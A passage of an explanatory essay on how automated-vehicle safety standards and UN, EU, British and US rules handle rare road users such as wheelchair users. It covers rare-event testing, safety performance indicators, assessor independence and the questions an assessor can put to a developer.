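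A fix may also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses. The two-vehicle calculation assumes that every fix succeeds, so failed fixes would make both cases worse.

Koopman expects the problem to remain unsolved for the foreseeable future. However, the essay defines every mistake by a vehicle without an equipment defect as an edge case, even missing ordinary pedestrians because its developers trained it badly. Examples of such mistakes do not show how many come from a heavy tail and how many from common weaknesses that better training could remove.

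Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why rare events also make training difficult. A neural network learns by using samples of data to estimate how its parameters should change. If only a share ρ of the samples contains safety-critical events, the rest add random noise to the estimate but no useful information. Assuming that this noise is equally strong in both kinds of sample, Liu and Feng prove that it increases the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/ρ. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large, and offsetting it takes at least a million times as many samples.

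Liu and Feng also describe a "dilemma zone" in which developers need large fleets to collect enough rare events, but cannot responsibly deploy those fleets until the vehicles have learned to handle such events.

Their first solution is to collect data from cars with human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so they cover the 69 billion miles needed to halve the rate in Koopman's second case in about eight days. In "shadow mode", the automated system runs in such a car without controlling it. If the driver brakes for somebody behind an umbrella and the software would have kept going, the disagreement marks a recording that engineers should examine.

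Recording disagreements between drivers and the software is a good way to address the shortage of miles, but only a fraction of cars have suitable sensors, and the team would still have to recognise and fix about 50,000 types of surprise. There is also no disagreement to record when a driver and the software both overlook a person.

### Searching instead of waiting

Simulation can produce rare events on demand. If a team samples scenarios at random, as often as they occur in traffic, the share that end in failure estimates the real failure rate. Searching where failures are likely finds more of them, but the raw count no longer estimates that rate.

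Importance sampling corrects the estimated failure rate when a team simulates rare conditions more often than they occur. Suppose 1% of real crossings happen at dusk, but the team sets half of its 10,000 simulated crossings at dusk. The vehicle fails in 200 of these 5,000 dusk crossings and in none of the others. Each failure has a weight of 1% ÷ 50% = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.02 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04%. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used an adaptive form of this method to test complete driving systems, including learned perception.

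Importance-sampling weights cannot account for a scenario that the simulator never generates. Koopman makes the same objection to simulation and closed test tracks, saying that each "only tests things you have thought of". Liu and Feng write that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which limits most such methods to simple scenarios. Simulated road users must also behave very realistically, because an error of 1 in 10,000 in the probability of some behaviour can swamp the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

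Mcity, a research partnership led by the University of Michigan, surrounds a real test vehicle with virtual traffic trained to create rare dangerous situations. This helps more with rare behaviour, such as a sudden cut-in, than with rare appearances, because a real camera cannot see a virtual car.

The truck developer Kodiak describes a search that does not require engineers to imagine the object. In *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, a company account, Smith says Kodiak's BreakPoint tool injects realistic errors into the signals inside the driving system and searches for those that lead to a collision. The tool found that perception could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles, an error the company estimates would occur once in tens of thousands of miles on the road. The results go into a risk model that multiplies a scenario's frequency by the likelihood and severity of a collision.

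Searching through errors helps with unlisted objects because one simulated error can stand for many of them. Umbrellas, costumes and mattresses, for example, can each make a person disappear from the object list for two seconds. But the risk model also needs the rate at which unlisted objects cause that error, and the simulation cannot determine it. The stalled-vehicle example is also far more common than a surprise that occurs once in 100 billion miles. Smith's account describes what Kodiak does but gives no collision rates, so it does not establish how much risk remains.

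### Caution towards unfamiliar objects

A vehicle that brakes for anything solid in its lane does not need to identify the object as an overturned lorry or a sofa. In Koopman's second case, a general rule that handled 90% of the types of surprise would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million to 10 million miles. The team would have to drive 230 billion miles to achieve the same by finding and fixing types one at a time.

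The rule works only if some sensor registers the object and the vehicle responds appropriately. The vehicle also has to assume that an unknown object might move. The software in Xing and colleagues' road sweeper did not assume this, and steered around unrecognised people. Some surprises are not obstacles, such as a construction worker's sign, which a general obstacle detector does not help the vehicle understand.

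Developers can also add a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data, but harmless objects so outnumber dangerous ones that even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a vehicle passes 1,000 objects an hour, and one in 10 million is both unfamiliar and dangerous. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless objects, it raises a false alarm about every 10 hours, while the vehicle meets a dangerous object only every 10,000 hours. That is about 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous object. Slowing down a little for each alarm may be tolerable, but braking hard would cause the rear-end collisions that ISO uses as an example of harm.

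The vehicle's response to an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. SMIRK's monitor is meant to stop the simulated vehicle from braking for cones, but it might also reject an unusual pedestrian. The vehicle would then fail to brake because of a safety measure.

Robotaxi companies use remote assistants for situations that the vehicle cannot handle. Koopman considers them essential for general robotaxi service at present, but notes that the vehicle first has to detect when it needs help, and machine learning tends to be over-confident on edge cases. The assistant then needs an accurate picture of the scene, enough time and the ability to act, and may still make a mistake. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 14 m every second, so an assistant can help a stopped vehicle but cannot tell a moving one to brake for a wheelchair user in time.

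### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600 connects measurements from the road directly to claims in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) quotes the standard's definition of a safety performance indicator (SPI) as a metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to respond.

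Clause 16.1.1 of UL 4600 mandates safety performance indicators (SPIs) in the safety case. Later clauses cover how to define them, collect violations and use the data to improve the product. Lagging indicators count past events, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to warn before a serious loss, for example by counting unexpected activations of a fail-safe. A note in Section 16 says it is not acceptable to rely on lagging indicators alone. Koopman (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, suggests further examples, including how often a vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how often perception misses objects and how often several sensors fail together.

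Leading indicators matter because companies release vehicles before proving how safe they are. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* defends this practice. It proposes running a trial without safety drivers once other tests have been convincing, tracking it carefully, and withdrawing the vehicle if incidents exceed the safety goal. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) also accepts release under uncertainty, but would require developers to respond to every incident, including near misses, rather than wait for several fatal crashes. This second approach is much safer for a rare class, which contributes so little to the incident rate that it could suffer many collisions before the total exceeded the goal.

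A safety performance indicator (SPI) helps protect wheelchair users only if it is tied to a claim about them. An SPI for the claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians averages over all pedestrians, so failures to detect those in wheelchairs may not show up in it. Ratiu and colleagues note that safety cases are so large that developers can attach SPIs to only some of the claims.

### An indicator for wheelchair users

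Take the earlier vehicle with three sensors, which brakes if at least two of them detect a person. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, meets about ten wheelchair users a day. The developer could define two indicators, with invented alarm levels:

| | Lagging | Leading |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system misses at most 1 wheelchair user in 2,000 | Each sensor misses at most 1.3% of wheelchair users |
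| Measurement | Encounters in which at least two sensors miss the person | Encounters in which one sensor misses a person whom the other two detect |
| Alarm level | 4 misses in 2,000 encounters | 22 misses by one sensor in 1,000 encounters |
| Time to collect the data | 200 days | 100 days |
| Chance of a false alarm at the permitted rate | About 2% | About 1% |

The alarm levels are above the expected numbers of misses, 1 and 13, because chance alone often produces a few more. An alarm at the first miss would have a 63% chance of going off within 200 days even if the system exactly met its target.

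The leading indicator is essential for a rare class. Suppose a new model of wheelchair triples the lidar's miss rate to 3.9%. The system as a whole would then miss about 1 wheelchair user in 850, more than twice the permitted rate. The leading indicator would typically reach its alarm level in about eight weeks, but the lagging indicator would have only about a 21% chance of raising an alarm in 200 days.

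### When a miss leaves no trace

Neither indicator works if all three sensors miss the same person. When only one or two miss the person, the log still contains a disagreement between sensors, even if the vote rejected the one correct detection. When all three do, the log shows an empty road and no hard braking, and unless the vehicle hits the person, nothing distinguishes the recording from thousands of others.

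Suppose umbrellas hide 20 of 1,000 wheelchair users from all three sensors, and each sensor misses 1.3% of the remaining 980. The log contains only about 980 encounters, because the hidden people are left out of both the total and the recorded misses. Both indicators therefore look normal, but the system misses more than 2% of wheelchair users, over 40 times the permitted share.

Ratiu and colleagues describe the general problem. A violated threshold shows that a claim is false, but the claim can also be false when no threshold is violated. They propose additional monitors, called meta-SPIs, to find gaps in the set of indicators. One detects vehicle-level losses that occurred without an alarm from any lower-level indicator. This monitor would reveal the umbrella problem, but only after a loss.

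To find such misses earlier, developers need information from sources that do not share the vehicle's blind spots. Passengers and passers-by can report near misses. Roadside cameras can supply an independent count, and volunteers can cross in front of vehicles at times known to the testers. People can also review random recordings, though this is slow for a rare class. If they watched 1% of the fleet's driving, which is 100 hours a day, they would see one wheelchair user every ten days.

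### After an alarm

Ratiu and colleagues divide the response into changes to the safety case and its indicators, to fleet operation, and to the system itself. If the lidar indicator for wheelchair users raises an alarm, engineers first trace the cause to the new wheelchair model. While they work on a fix, the operator can reduce speed or avoid certain areas. In an extreme case, it can ground the fleet, an option that Nolte and colleagues regard as part of a good safety culture. The developer then collects images and laser scans of the new model, retrains the detector, repeats the tests for the other classes and updates the safety case.

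UL 4600 requires developers to link SPI data to the configuration that produced it, and to consider whether an update also requires new SPIs. At ten encounters a day, a developer who releases software every month collects only about 300 encounters per version, too few for either indicator. Replaying old recordings through the new software could help justify combining data from several versions.

A developer may also argue that it can monitor unusual situations and respond to near misses quickly enough to prevent a similar case from causing a loss (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019, *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*). How well this approach works depends on the number of types of surprise. In the case with 100 types, an immediate fix after each first occurrence would prevent about 900 of the 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. With 100,000 types, it would prevent about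 5.

As the fleet grows, there is also less time to find the cause, retrain and test before the next encounter. If a type occurs once in 100 million miles, a fleet that drives 300,000 miles a day meets it about once a year, and a fleet 100 times as large meets it every three or four days.

Koopman and colleagues point out that the argument must also deal with edge cases that occur together. A power cut can confuse many robotaxis at once and overwhelm the remote assistants. On Halloween, a fleet may meet its first pedestrians in dinosaur costumes all on the same evening, before anybody has analysed the first near miss.

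## Judging what a claim of conformity shows

A robotaxi developer may tell a licensing city that its vehicle conforms to one of the three documents. The claim means the developer has done the work that document requires. It is evidence about wheelchair users only if that work included setting a limit for them and testing it. In the table, "absent" means that public sources show no requirement, recommendation or example on the point.

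| | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing rare objects and conditions | Required, though Annex B only illustrates what to list | Required: teams have to consider every prompt | Recommended, as a source of AI safety requirements |
| Target per class | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Data per class | Absent | Absent, though the scope covers biased or incomplete data | Required only where an AI safety requirement covers the class |
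| Test per condition | Required for known hazardous scenarios | Absent: the developer chooses the tests | Required within the specified input space |
| Argument about unknowns | Required | Recommended: UL expects teams to add to its lists | Absent as a separate step |
| Field monitoring | Required | Required | Required, with re-approval after changes |

The grades for UL 4600 are based on the 2019 voting draft and the published scope of the third edition, so some of them could differ under the current text. The first and last grades for ISO/PAS 8800 are based on *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. According to that paper, the specification recommends deriving AI safety requirements from several sources, including the definition of the input space and weaknesses found in operation.

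The lack of a separate target for each class weakens most of the other rows. Without a target for wheelchair users, nobody can show that 30 images of them are too few, a test with them has no pass mark, and a field indicator has no alarm level. A developer could apparently do everything marked "required" while setting only a single target for "people".

### Who checks the work

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may be an employee of the developer. The developer therefore does not have to hire UL or any other outside firm, as the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirms. The company that sells assessments under the UL name is separate from the non-profit organisation that publishes the standard.

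The safety case can stay confidential. The assessment report states how far the developer conforms to the standard, but not what the safety case contains. A buyer who sees only the report cannot tell how many encounters with wheelchair users support the claim about them.

A buyer should also ask which edition the claim refers to, because developers may still claim conformance using an older edition during a reasonable transition period. The edition could matter for rare objects because the second edition revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking.

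Public sources describe no matching rule on independent assessors for ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800, though the paid texts may contain one. Both documents provide for an evaluation of the finished argument, so a buyer can ask who did it, whether that person could have stopped the release, and whether they saw separate results for each object class.

### What companies disclose

Public statements often describe using a standard without claiming conformity to it. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a page for the general public, says that carmakers and robotaxi operators have been using UL 4600's "processes and elements" to help develop their safety cases. A company can use elements of a standard without meeting all of its requirements.

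Kodiak gives more detail about its methods. In the company's account, Smith calls ISO 21448 the most relevant standard for hazards that arise when everything works as intended, and presents Kodiak's tools as a practical way to achieve the standard's central objective. The account contains no claim of conformity with the standard and no mention of an independent audit.

Kodiak's risk model estimates collision rates at several levels of severity and compares them with benchmarks for human drivers. It also calculates the uncertainty of each estimate, and missing evidence counts against the vehicle. Counting missing evidence this way is a good rule for rare classes, because it prevents a developer from treating the absence of recorded collisions with wheelchair users as proof of safety. But the account gives no results by object class or condition, so an outsider cannot see how the rule affected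 the estimates for any of them.

Smith also says that the model moves scenarios from "known hazardous" to "known not hazardous". Estimating a risk cannot do that by itself. Kodiak has to change the vehicle or its ODD, or show that the behaviour was never hazardous. An assessor should ask which of these Kodiak did for each scenario.

Companies have reasons not to publish more. A miss rate for one object class means little without the scoring rules, the distances and the response of the rest of the vehicle, and competitors could learn from it. Neither reason justifies leaving the figures uncalculated, because companies can show them to an assessor in confidence.

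Most published figures are aggregates. The UL Standards & Engagement page reports 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for conventional ones, but not how severe the crashes were or who was hurt. By that measure, a car that other drivers often bump at low speed would look worse than one that rarely crashes but hits wheelchair users when it does.

### The United Nations regulation

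The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts that share a technical basis and cover Level 3 and above. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose to turn into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise each other's approvals.

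Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The regulation is adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The rules require a safety case and an audited safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's processes for managing safety. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Authorities review the safety case and audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. This summary of the drafts doesn't mention ISO 21448, UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800, but a developer could reuse much of a safety case written for UL 4600.

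Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the approach as based on safety assurance rather than explicit performance metrics, so it sets no minimum recall for wheelchair users. Much depends on how authorities compare the vehicle with a careful driver. If they compare total harm, a vehicle could make up for hitting wheelchair users by avoiding other crashes. If they compare scenario by scenario, it could not, because a careful driver would notice someone crossing in a wheelchair.

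A guidance document could settle this. It covers the evidence manufacturers should provide and the structure of the safety case, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### The European Union's separate criterion for each scenario

EU law goes further than any of the three documents on one point that matters for rare classes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. In its original 2022 wording, it requires the manufacturer's validation to show two things:

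- The vehicle does not increase the overall level of risk compared with manually driven vehicles.
- It does not increase the risk in any of the safety-relevant scenarios either.

The first criterion alone would allow deaths to be concentrated in one group of road users. The regulation suggests an overall level of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day could cause one death about every 2.7 years. If the fleet met a wheelchair user once in 1,000 hours and all the victims were wheelchair users, one encounter in 10,000 would be fatal. The second criterion rules this out, provided that "a wheelchair user crosses" is a scenario of its own. If the manufacturer's scenario is "a pedestrian crosses", the risk to wheelchair users is again averaged with the risk to other pedestrians.

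The regulation also requires the system to detect and respond to whatever is relevant in its ODD, and the examples include rare road users and objects such as wheelchair users, debris and lost cargo. The minimum track tests use pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles, cars and obstacles such as a dustbin or a fallen traffic sign, but no wheelchair users.

At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h. A mobility scooter crossing at 12 km/h fits neither description. However, the authority can add tests, and it must check some scenarios that are critical for detection. The regulation gives the example of an object that is difficult to detect.

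ISO 21448 has an indirect role in the regulation. The regulation's term "operational safety" covers much the same ground as SOTIF, including missed detections that occur without any fault. Manufacturers must define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, as in ISO 21448. Assessors of the safety concept must be competent in ISO 26262 and in ISO/PAS 21448, the provisional version of 2019. That provision applies to the assessors and does not require the manufacturer to conform to either standard. It does not mention UL 4600, and ISO/PAS 8800 did not exist at the time.

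The regulation also lets an authority see detailed results without making them public. The manufacturer holds the confidential hazard analysis but must open it for inspection, for example at its engineering site, and retain it for ten years after production ends. Because the authority carries out spot checks, an assessor has to know which results to ask for. An assessor who samples only common scenarios could approve a vehicle that performs poorly in a rare one.

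The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the change removed the limit on the number of vehicles for automated valet parking. The small-series scheme limits registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, and valet parking is the first use the Commission has exempted from that limit.

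### Britain and the United States

Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help enable deployment in Britain by providing a uniform approach to safety and approval. British authorities would then have a safety case to review, but the rules would not by themselves turn any of the three documents into law.

The United States has no binding federal safety rule specifically for automated driving. UL Standards & Engagement says that companies follow UL 4600 voluntarily, although some states have their own requirements. The Department of Transportation published the draft of the global regulation for comment in January 2026, but the regulation would take effect in the United States only through a separate domestic rule.

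The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, is instead updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, the agency opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. The proposed guidance includes chapters on safety cases, safety management systems, and verification and validation methods. An American buyer who wants results for wheelchair users therefore has to ask for them in the contract.

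### How a low rating can bypass SOTIF

A developer may apply ISO 21448 carefully and still leave the component that misses rare objects out of the analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, attributes this omission to a misunderstanding about ratings under ISO 26262.

That standard rates a hazard by its severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The rating is either one of four integrity levels, from A to D, or "quality management" (QM), which brings no special safety requirements. Some teams conclude that a component rated QM is irrelevant to safety and give it no SOTIF analysis.

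The paper's example is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the function. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Both analyses in the paper give this hazard a severity of S2 (severe injuries, survival probable) and a controllability of C2 (normally controllable), but they reach different conclusions:

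| Analysis | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | E2, low probability | QM, no safety requirement |
| ISO 21448 | Not considered | Assessment of the residual risk required |

The rating is low because exposure is low. With the same severity and controllability, medium exposure would have led to level A and high exposure to level B. Hazards involving rare objects are especially likely to be rated QM for this reason. Even a hazard with the highest severity, S3, is rated QM if exposure is very low and drivers can normally control it, whereas with high exposure it would get level C.

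The team in the example also argues that the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. According to the paper, however, drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation, and they have a reason to trust a function that the car offers them.

Skipping the SOTIF analysis of the perception software also affects the work under ISO/PAS 8800. The team doesn't look for triggering conditions in that software, so its AI safety requirements and data cover none. The developer can then present complete documents for every component it analysed, even though it didn't analyse the perception software.

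The paper calls the misunderstanding persistent but gives no survey or incident data to show how common it is. It also assumes, without showing, that the risk in its example exceeds the acceptance criterion. The mistake lies in how teams apply the standards, since ISO 21448 contains no exemption for QM components. An assessor can check for it quickly by comparing the list of all perception components with those in the SOTIF analysis.

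Even the requirements that the paper derives as a remedy show why an assessor should not rely on a high percentage alone. The software has to classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it classifies five times a second, the rate at which it has to update its confidence score, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in ten hours, so the protection comes from the second limit.

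Another requirement allows accuracy to differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between dry and wet roads. This goes beyond average accuracy, but software that is 99% accurate on dry roads and 97% accurate on wet ones would still meet the requirement, even though its error rate is three times as high on wet roads.

The loophole could also appear in regulation. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal from the UN's work on AI in vehicles to match the rigour of risk management to the risk of each application, using both the ISO 26262 rating and the ISO 21448 risk assessment. Authorities would catch the hands-off example if they used both, but would repeat the mistake if they used only the ISO 26262 rating.

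### The defence of leaving the figures open

Supporters of the three documents can say that it is wrong to blame a process standard for containing no figures, because its purpose is to make developers find the hazards, set justified limits and show that they have met those limits. The right limit depends on the design, as the calculation for vehicles with one and three sensors showed, so a fixed minimum recall for wheelchair users would be too strict for some vehicles and too lenient for others. Developers could also reach the required figure by choosing easy test images.

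The UN rules support the defence, since they also leave performance metrics to the manufacturer. In UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala also calls it an open question how to derive a model's acceptable performance from the vehicle's acceptance criteria. A fixed figure would therefore be more precise than current methods can justify.

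This is a convincing case against prescribing the number, but not against requiring the developer to set one. The EU regulation requires a criterion for each safety-relevant scenario but lets the manufacturer choose its value. A process standard could do the same for each class of vulnerable road user, though this would require more test data and lead to more arguments about where to draw the lines between classes. Until a standard does this, the assessor has to ask the developer for its criterion for each class.

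### Questions for the developer

Madala, too, warns against assuming that a model's overall accuracy holds for every age group and style of clothing. Madala would first check whether a metric helps to show that the vehicle meets its acceptance criteria. A figure for wheelchair users can also fail this check, for example if it includes people 100 m away on the pavement.

Madala also observes that engineers tend to assume pedestrians will never cross a highway, although about 18% of US pedestrian deaths occur on freeways and highways. An assessor should therefore ask about assumptions as well as results.

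The answers in the table are invented. Each may be true, but each would show that the developer relies on an average:

| Question | Answer that shows reliance on an average |
|---|---|
| How often does the system miss wheelchair users who are in its path? | "It detects 96% of all road users." |
| What limit did you set for them, and why? | "The vehicle causes less harm in total than human drivers." |
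| Which triggering conditions have their own test result? | "The test set includes all kinds of weather." |
| How many different people and wheelchairs did you test? | "We have 20,000 images of pedestrians." |
| Which objects have no label or share one with another class? | "We use the classes of a standard dataset." |
| Do your sensors fail independently for this class? | "Over all objects, they rarely fail together." |
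| Which perception components did the SOTIF analysis leave out? | "Only those where exposure is too low to matter." |
| Who did you assume would not be on this road? | "Pedestrians there are too rare to affect the results." |
| In which part of the input space do you miss your target? | "We meet it over the input space as a whole." |
| Which field indicator would reveal a problem with a new wheelchair model? | "Our collision rate keeps falling." |
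| Which classes got worse after the last update? | "The overall score went up." |

The assessor should ask for the underlying counts as well as the percentages, because zero misses in 20 encounters is only weak evidence of a low miss rate. Repeating the test on the same images does not add evidence because, as Madala explains, developers can make a model give the same output, right or wrong, every time it receives the same input.

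A developer's admission that it has no figure for wheelchair users is more useful than any answer in the table, because the buyer can then ask for staged tests, a lower speed or a smaller service area until the figure exists.

Some of the questions need rewording for an end-to-end system, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to the driving decision. Such a system may not produce a list of detected objects, in which case there is no recall to report. The assessor can still ask how often the vehicle failed to brake for a wheelchair user, at what speeds and in what light. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, and GlobalAutoRegs lists limited transparency and the difficulty of tracing causes after an accident among the concerns.
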